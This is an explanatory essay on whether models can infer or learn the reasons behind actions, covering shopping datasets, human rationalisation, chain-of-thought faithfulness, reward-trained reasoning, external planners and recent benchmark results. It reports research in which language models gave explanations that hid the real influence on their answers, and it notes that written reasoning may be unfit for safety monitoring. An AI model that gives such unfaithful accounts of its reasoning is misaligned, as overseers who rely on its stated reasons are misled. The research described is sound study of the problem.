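The obvious way to check an inferred reason is to ask the person, preferably before they forget it. *OPeRA* (2025) recorded what online shoppers saw and did, surveyed and interviewed them about their backgrounds and preferences, and asked for their reasons for some actions. The full dataset has 692 shopping sessions and 28,904 recorded actions, but only 604 reasons, or about one for every 48 actions.

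Researchers can use these reasons to test a model directly by hiding a shopper's reason, asking the model to infer it from the session, and comparing the two. But a filtered version of the dataset has only 207 reasons. If a model's reason matched the shopper's in 60% of cases, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, too wide to rank models that perform similarly. The 51 shoppers who took part also gave several reasons each on average, so the data contain fewer than 207 independent cases.

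Because such reasons are scarce, researchers often generate them. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a reason for each of 230,965 actions on Amazon's website, over 380 times as many reasons as *OPeRA* has. It then repeated the experiment on *OPeRA* to see whether its conclusions held there.

In about 86% of the 31,865 Amazon sessions, the shopper left without buying anything, and a model may have to guess why. Perhaps the price was too high, the shopper wanted to compare another site, or dinner was ready. A model can always write a sensible reason for leaving, but the record may contain nothing that favours one reason over another. Even a few hundred answers from shoppers about why they left would help show how often these guesses are wrong.

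ThoughtTrace, a larger dataset, contains notes that people wrote during conversations with language models. These notes helped predict people's next messages, but a note can improve a prediction without identifying what caused the message.

### When people and models rationalise

People can also be wrong about why they acted. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) reviews experiments in which people misidentified what had influenced them. In one, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, they did not mention position, and nearly all denied that it could have had any effect.

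This is rationalisation, which means explaining a choice afterwards with a plausible reason that did not produce it. The shoppers may have applied common beliefs about why anyone would choose a pair of stockings, as an outside observer would, so they were not necessarily lying. A model that inferred "the fabric felt better" would have matched the shoppers' explanation but been wrong about the cause.

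People's reports are still useful despite such errors. A bookkeeper who says "the supplier admitted a double charge on the phone" is probably right, and is reporting an event that a recording could have missed. Reports are likely to be less reliable about influences that people do not notice, such as the position of an item. Asking people at the time of the decision reduces forgetting but does not help them report influences they never noticed.

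Language models rationalise too. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. The experimenters knew the real influence because they had introduced it, just as the researchers in the stocking study knew that the stockings were identical.

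Researchers can also test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by editing that reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes before the model answered. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need that part of the text. They found that models relied heavily on their reasoning in some tasks and largely ignored it in others. The swap by Zhu and colleagues is the same kind of test, and MIRI planned another that would edit its authors' written thoughts.

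These edits can show whether a model's reasoning affects its own answer, but not whether that reasoning matches a demonstrator's. To test that, researchers would need to change the demonstrator's situation. In the stocking experiment, they could rearrange the stockings and see whether people's choices depended on position. For the gambles, they could split one outcome into two without changing the odds or amounts, and see whether people liked the option less.

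### Training on meaningless traces

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly and colleagues question whether models trained on written reasons perform better because of those reasons. They trained transformers to find paths through mazes, using logs of the search algorithm A* as the intermediate text, so a program could check every step of the reasoning as well as the final path. Models trained on correct logs did better than models trained on paths alone, but they often wrote invalid logs and still found correct paths.

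The team then paired each maze with a log from an unrelated problem. Models trained on these mismatched logs did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Stechly and colleagues conclude that requiring the intermediate text to make sense is "unnecessary and potentially very misleading" if the goal is only better performance. They also advise against relying on such text to monitor AI systems where safety is critical.

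Given this, Searchformer's gain from A* logs may have come partly from having more text to write before the answer. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper with a similar view, criticises researchers who look for human-like patterns in models' intermediate text, including those who recently claimed to find "societies of thought" there.

*State over Tokens* (2025) offers a way to understand these results. A language model starts each pass through its network afresh, and the text it has written so far carries the state of its computation from one pass to the next. The text can do this even if its English meaning doesn't describe the computation. Similarly, someone might keep count by writing a private mark after each item. They would need the marks to keep count, but another person could misread them completely.

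This account is compatible with the swap experiment, in which one model's text greatly improved another's predictions. The text carried information that both models could use, but some of that information may not have been in the ordinary meaning of the sentences.

The maze result cannot extend to every problem. In the parity problem, intermediate answers help because they show which bits belong together, and answers copied from a different string would not show this. Likewise, the backward trace in a star graph has to follow that graph's edges. The answer to a maze, by contrast, is a whole path, so a model given a meaningless log still trains on the correct steps. Li and colleagues' robot experiment also suggests that the content of the text can matter.

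The result therefore shows that a gain in performance is not enough to establish that the content of the reasons mattered, though it does not show that content never matters. An experiment on bookkeeping could include a third model, trained on the same actions with the reasons shuffled between rows. If that model did as well as one trained on correctly matched reasons, the improvement would not be evidence of why the bookkeeper coloured any particular row.

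## Learning to plan from reward, and adding an external planner

A model can also learn to plan without an expert. Developers can reward it for correct results and let it work out how to reach them, which requires neither expert actions nor written reasons. But reward has worked best on language models that had already picked up useful habits from text, so it is a less serious challenge to the structured view than it seems. Developers can also leave the planning to a separate program and use the model to describe the problem or suggest plans. This is the clearest example of the structured view, though the planner is only as good as the description of the problem it receives.

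### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero came to write long reasoning

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the best-known example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in January 2025. As Guo, Yang and colleagues explain in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), they started from a language model that had learned only to predict text. They gave it questions whose answers a program could check, mainly in mathematics and programming, and supplied no worked solutions. Training repeated four steps:

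1. The model received a question and an instruction to write out its reasoning before its answer.
2. It wrote a group of separate attempts.
3. A program rewarded the attempts with the right answer, and gave another reward for keeping the reasoning and the answer in their proper places.
4. Training made the attempts with above-average rewards more likely, as in Zhu and colleagues' work on gambles.

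The size of each change depends on how an attempt's reward r compares with the rest of its group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, and the model gets 4 of 16 attempts right. Each right attempt gets A = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt is right, it gets +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question.

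On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its attempts grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it more often rechecked a step or started again with another method. Training did not directly reward length or rechecking, but longer attempts and those with rechecking presumably reached the right answer more often, so training made them more common.

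The method works only if the model already gets the answer right some of the time. A model with a 15.6% chance on a question has about a 93% chance of getting at least one of 16 attempts right. If its chance on each attempt is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one success falls to 0.16%. The same problem stopped the Minecraft agent that started from random behaviour, which almost never earned a reward.

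### Habits that came from the text

Some of R1-Zero's reasoning habits existed before it was trained with rewards. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave mathematics questions to the model DeepSeek had started from and found that it already wrote passages reconsidering its own work.

They also traced part of the growth in length to the training formula, which divides each attempt's adjustment by the number of tokens in the attempt. A penalty of 0.58 comes to 0.0058 per token in a wrong attempt of 100 tokens, but only 0.00058 in one of 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong attempts less than short ones, so reasoning can get longer without getting better.

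In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues give the clearest evidence that the starting habits matter. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, with the same rewards on the number game Countdown. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked from dead ends much more often than Llama.

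Gandhi and colleagues then showed Llama worked examples containing these habits, after which it improved about as much as Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked nearly as well if they showed the same habits. Further pretraining on mathematical web text chosen for those habits also closed the gap. So the difference came from the habits, which ordinary text can supply. But these were small models playing one game, and a larger model may need less help.

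Researchers disagree about whether reward training teaches a model anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models solved more questions when given one attempt at each, but the original models matched or outperformed them when given hundreds. This suggests that training had mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find.

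That may be true of those training runs without being a general limit. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that its GPT-5.6 Sol model has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in math. No pretraining text contained that solution, though the model did learn from many proofs written by other people.

### When thinking pays

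Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, ask why a system rewarded only for results would learn to think, since a thought earns no reward and leaves the outside world unchanged. In their model, an agent is in a situation s and has a thought state τ. At each step, it either acts on the world or takes a "thought action", which changes only τ. For a language model, τ is the reasoning written so far.

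Let v(s, τ) be the total future reward that the agent can expect, and let γ again be the discount on later rewards. If a thought would change τ to τ′, training favours the thought only when

γ · v(s, τ′) > the value of every action available now

The agent must therefore already act better in thought state τ′ than in τ. Thinking lets it use abilities that it already has but would not otherwise use. If it has no such abilities, reward does not reinforce thinking.

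Hanna and Corrado tested whether language models meet this condition by asking 11 of them to add five four-digit numbers. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters was right 5.1% of the time when it had to answer immediately, and 96.1% of the time when the prompt also contained the partial sums. All the other models improved too. But the researchers supplied correct partial sums, so the models had only one addition left to do. The test shows that good thoughts would help these models, but it doesn't measure how often the models would write such thoughts themselves.

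Another of their results indicates how often that has to be. Let p₀ be the chance of success without the thought, p₁ the chance with it, and p_c the chance that the untrained agent has the thought. Thinking makes success easier to discover when

p_c · p₁ > p₀

With the Qwen figures, p_c must be above 0.051 / 0.961, or about 5.3%. A model that wrote correct partial sums in one attempt out of ten would be well above this threshold.

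The theory also oddly implies that a perfect agent never thinks, because it could take the right action immediately and avoid the delay. This assumes that the policy can store the right action for every situation. A network of fixed depth often cannot do this when the right action depends on a long calculation, so it may need to keep thinking however well it is trained.

A small experiment shows where useful thoughts might come from in a task that doesn't involve language. Hanna and Corrado built a five-by-five grid and recorded an agent that walked to the bottom right corner after outputting the letter A and to the top left after outputting B. They trained a network to imitate these records. They then gave it a new task, visiting the bottom right corner and then the top left, and rewarded it only for finishing.

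The network learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B and walk to the second. It learned much faster than a copy that could not output the letters, while networks without the earlier training never learned the task. The letters in the records amounted to one-word reasons, because each indicated where the demonstrator was about to go. The copy without letters made some progress by learning to move down two or three times in a row, which made it continue to the bottom corner. Its own actions could therefore partly replace the missing letters.

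Reward can also produce latent planning without any text or demonstrations. Hanna and Corrado describe networks that Guez and colleagues trained in 2019 by reward alone, and that seemed to plan. The games included Sokoban, in which one wrong push of a box can make a level unsolvable. In 2025, Bush and colleagues looked inside such a network and found that it proposed and evaluated sequences of future actions. The network's design helped by letting it process each position several times before moving, and so did the game, which can generate new levels and check every result.

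### Letting a program check the plan

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has long argued that language models cannot plan reliably by themselves. In 2022, his group introduced PlanBench, a collection of planning problems whose solutions can be checked by a program. Many come from Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. GPT-4 solved about a third of these. When the group gave the actions and relations misleading names but kept the rules the same, GPT-4 solved fewer than 5%. Renaming doesn't change which plans work, so GPT-4 was probably relying on familiar text more than on the rules.

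Models trained with reward to reason did much better. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (September 2024) that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. It solved about 24% of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. A conventional planning program solved all the problems in all three sets.

A 2025 test asked four language models to solve the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame, without running code. The models lost track of the tiles, made illegal moves and kept returning to earlier positions. When a program listed the legal moves at every turn, they solved none of the puzzles. The 8-puzzle has only 181,440 reachable positions, and a short search program can solve any of them almost instantly.

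Kambhampati's remedy is to divide the work. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues propose a loop:

1. The language model proposes a complete plan.
2. A set of programs called critics checks it. Some test whether every step is possible and the goal is reached, and others test matters of style or preference.
3. If a critic finds a fault, a controller adds the fault to the prompt and the model proposes another plan.
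4. The loop ends when the plan passes or the system runs out of attempts.

Suppose a firm has $10,000 in the bank and bills of $6,000 and $5,000, and a customer will pay it $4,000 on Tuesday morning. The model proposes paying both bills on Monday. A critic calculates that the balance would fall to −$1,000 and sends the plan back. The model moves the second payment to Tuesday afternoon, which leaves $3,000, and the plan passes.

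If the critics are correct and complete, every plan that comes out of the loop is valid, however unreliable the model is, but the loop may produce no plan at all. With GPT-4, it solved 82% of ordinary Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds, but only about 10% of the renamed ones. If each attempt had an independent one-third chance of success, 15 attempts would have solved more than 99% of the ordinary problems. Evidently GPT-4 could not solve some problems however many attempts it had, so the loop still requires a model that can propose good plans.

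The critics must encode what each action does, which makes them a kind of world model. LeCun's planner would learn its world model from data, whereas in Kambhampati's system people usually write it, sometimes with a language model's help. The approach suits payments and blocks better than deciding whether an invoice looks suspicious.

### Translating the problem for a solver

A formalizer leaves even less of the planning to the model. The model translates a description of the problem into a formal language, usually PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), and a conventional solver finds the plan. One PDDL file gives the rules, for example that the hand can lift a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. A second file lists the objects, the starting position and the goal.

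Translation is easier than planning because there is less to get right. 30 blocks give 870 possible facts of the form "this block is on that one", and the model has to state the true ones. A planner can choose from about 1,800 actions, counting each combination of blocks separately, which gives about 10³² sequences of ten actions. Most of these sequences are impossible, but the planner still has to find one that works.

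*On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) found that formalizing problems in PDDL often, but not always, beat planning directly. Strong models such as GPT-4o could write all the PDDL, but some others, including a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama, could not.

*Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Blocksworld problems with up to 100 blocks, using Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and an older Qwen coding model.

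When planning directly, all three models were at or below 20% accuracy by 30 blocks. As a formalizer, Gemini stayed at 100% up to 100 blocks, while Qwen stayed above 70% up to 80 blocks and then dropped to 30% at 100. When Qwen translated one sentence at a time, it returned to 100%.

The comparison behind these figures is uneven. The researchers gave the formalizers a correct file of rules and, because the solver ran out of time on large problems, counted a correct translation as a success even without a finished plan. The models that planned directly had to write out every step.

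Those models also probably didn't fail for lack of lookahead. Any Blocksworld problem can be solved by simply putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up, and Jiang and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. For 30 blocks, this method takes up to about 120 actions. A model that gets each action right 99% of the time completes 120 of them without a mistake only 30% of the time, so losing track of the blocks could explain much of the failure.

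Formalizers struggle when a short description stands for a large problem. "There are 10,000 blocks, and the even-numbered ones are in one stack" is one sentence in English but thousands of lines of PDDL. On descriptions like this, direct planning almost always failed, and formalizing often got worse as the problems grew. Jiang and colleagues therefore asked the models to write a short Python program that generates the PDDL. This worked better in nearly every setting, and the stronger models stayed accurate at every problem size in the main tests.

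A solver also cannot detect a mistake in the translation. Of the Qwen errors the researchers analysed, 57% involved missing goals and 64% involved starting facts that were not in the problem. If a model leaves out a payment deadline, the solver can return a valid schedule that misses it, and a critic working from the same translation will approve the schedule.

There appear to be no comparable results for the strongest models of late 2026. The Flash models are cheaper members of their families, so their collapse at 30 blocks is weak evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 could do. Current agents can also write and run code, which makes it harder to distinguish a model that plans from a model with an external planner. An agent facing the 8-puzzle can write the search program itself, so the search still runs outside the network but a designer doesn't have to add it.

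### What the adapted setup added on ARC-AGI-3

The newest agents do well on a harder kind of planning test, ARC-AGI-3. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all of the games. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, which *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) calls a provider adapter. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

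The adapter contains neither a planner nor the rules of the games, so the 30-point gap isn't strong evidence for the structured view. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, described the two setups in September, when it tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations so that they still fit in the model's context.

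| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The adapter therefore adds memory. On the standard setup, a model has to work out again what a lever does if it didn't write it down. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the adapter cut the number of tokens by 49% in games that GPT-6 Astra solved both with and without it. OpenAI found that the same two changes tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, Sol went from failing after the first level to solving all six.

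Constantin's headline gives the adapter too much credit, since the model still had to discover the rules and make the plans. The article also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to "none". There should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the adapter may have helped mostly by keeping the history of the game. The result could also reflect latent planning or notes that the model wrote in its ordinary output, and the score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

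GPT-6 Astra did at least some of its planning in writing. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, with logical rules for how each game worked and a shorthand it invented to track the state and plan moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, found this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", as he wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It supports his claim that such models are useful for planning, but not the further claim that designers have to build them in, because GPT-6 Astra wrote its own. Marcus also points out that little is known about how the system works or how robust this ability is. Without knowing what OpenAI trained it on, nobody outside the company can say how much of the ability came from text, rewards or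 examples of similar games.

### Work without an automatic check

Rewards and critics both depend on someone being able to tell a good result from a bad one, and the performance of current agents varies with how easily that can be done. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The tests measure the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish some checkable tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can manage is doubling about every 3.6 months. Completing such tasks requires sustained planning, whatever form it takes inside the system.

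Tasks that call for judgement gave different results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The best designs came from Claude Opus 5.5 and, as Faisal notes, rated "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it.

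Ordinary office work seems to fall on the harder side. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

The lack of a reward signal is a natural explanation for this gap, but not the only one. METR has only a few judgement tasks, and employees may rely on knowledge of their organisation that a model never receives. If the explanation is right, recordings would be more useful for the parts of a job that a program can't check. A model could learn to balance a ledger from reward, because a program can check the result. But no program can check whether an invoice deserved a second look, and the bookkeeper's past decisions may be the best evidence available.
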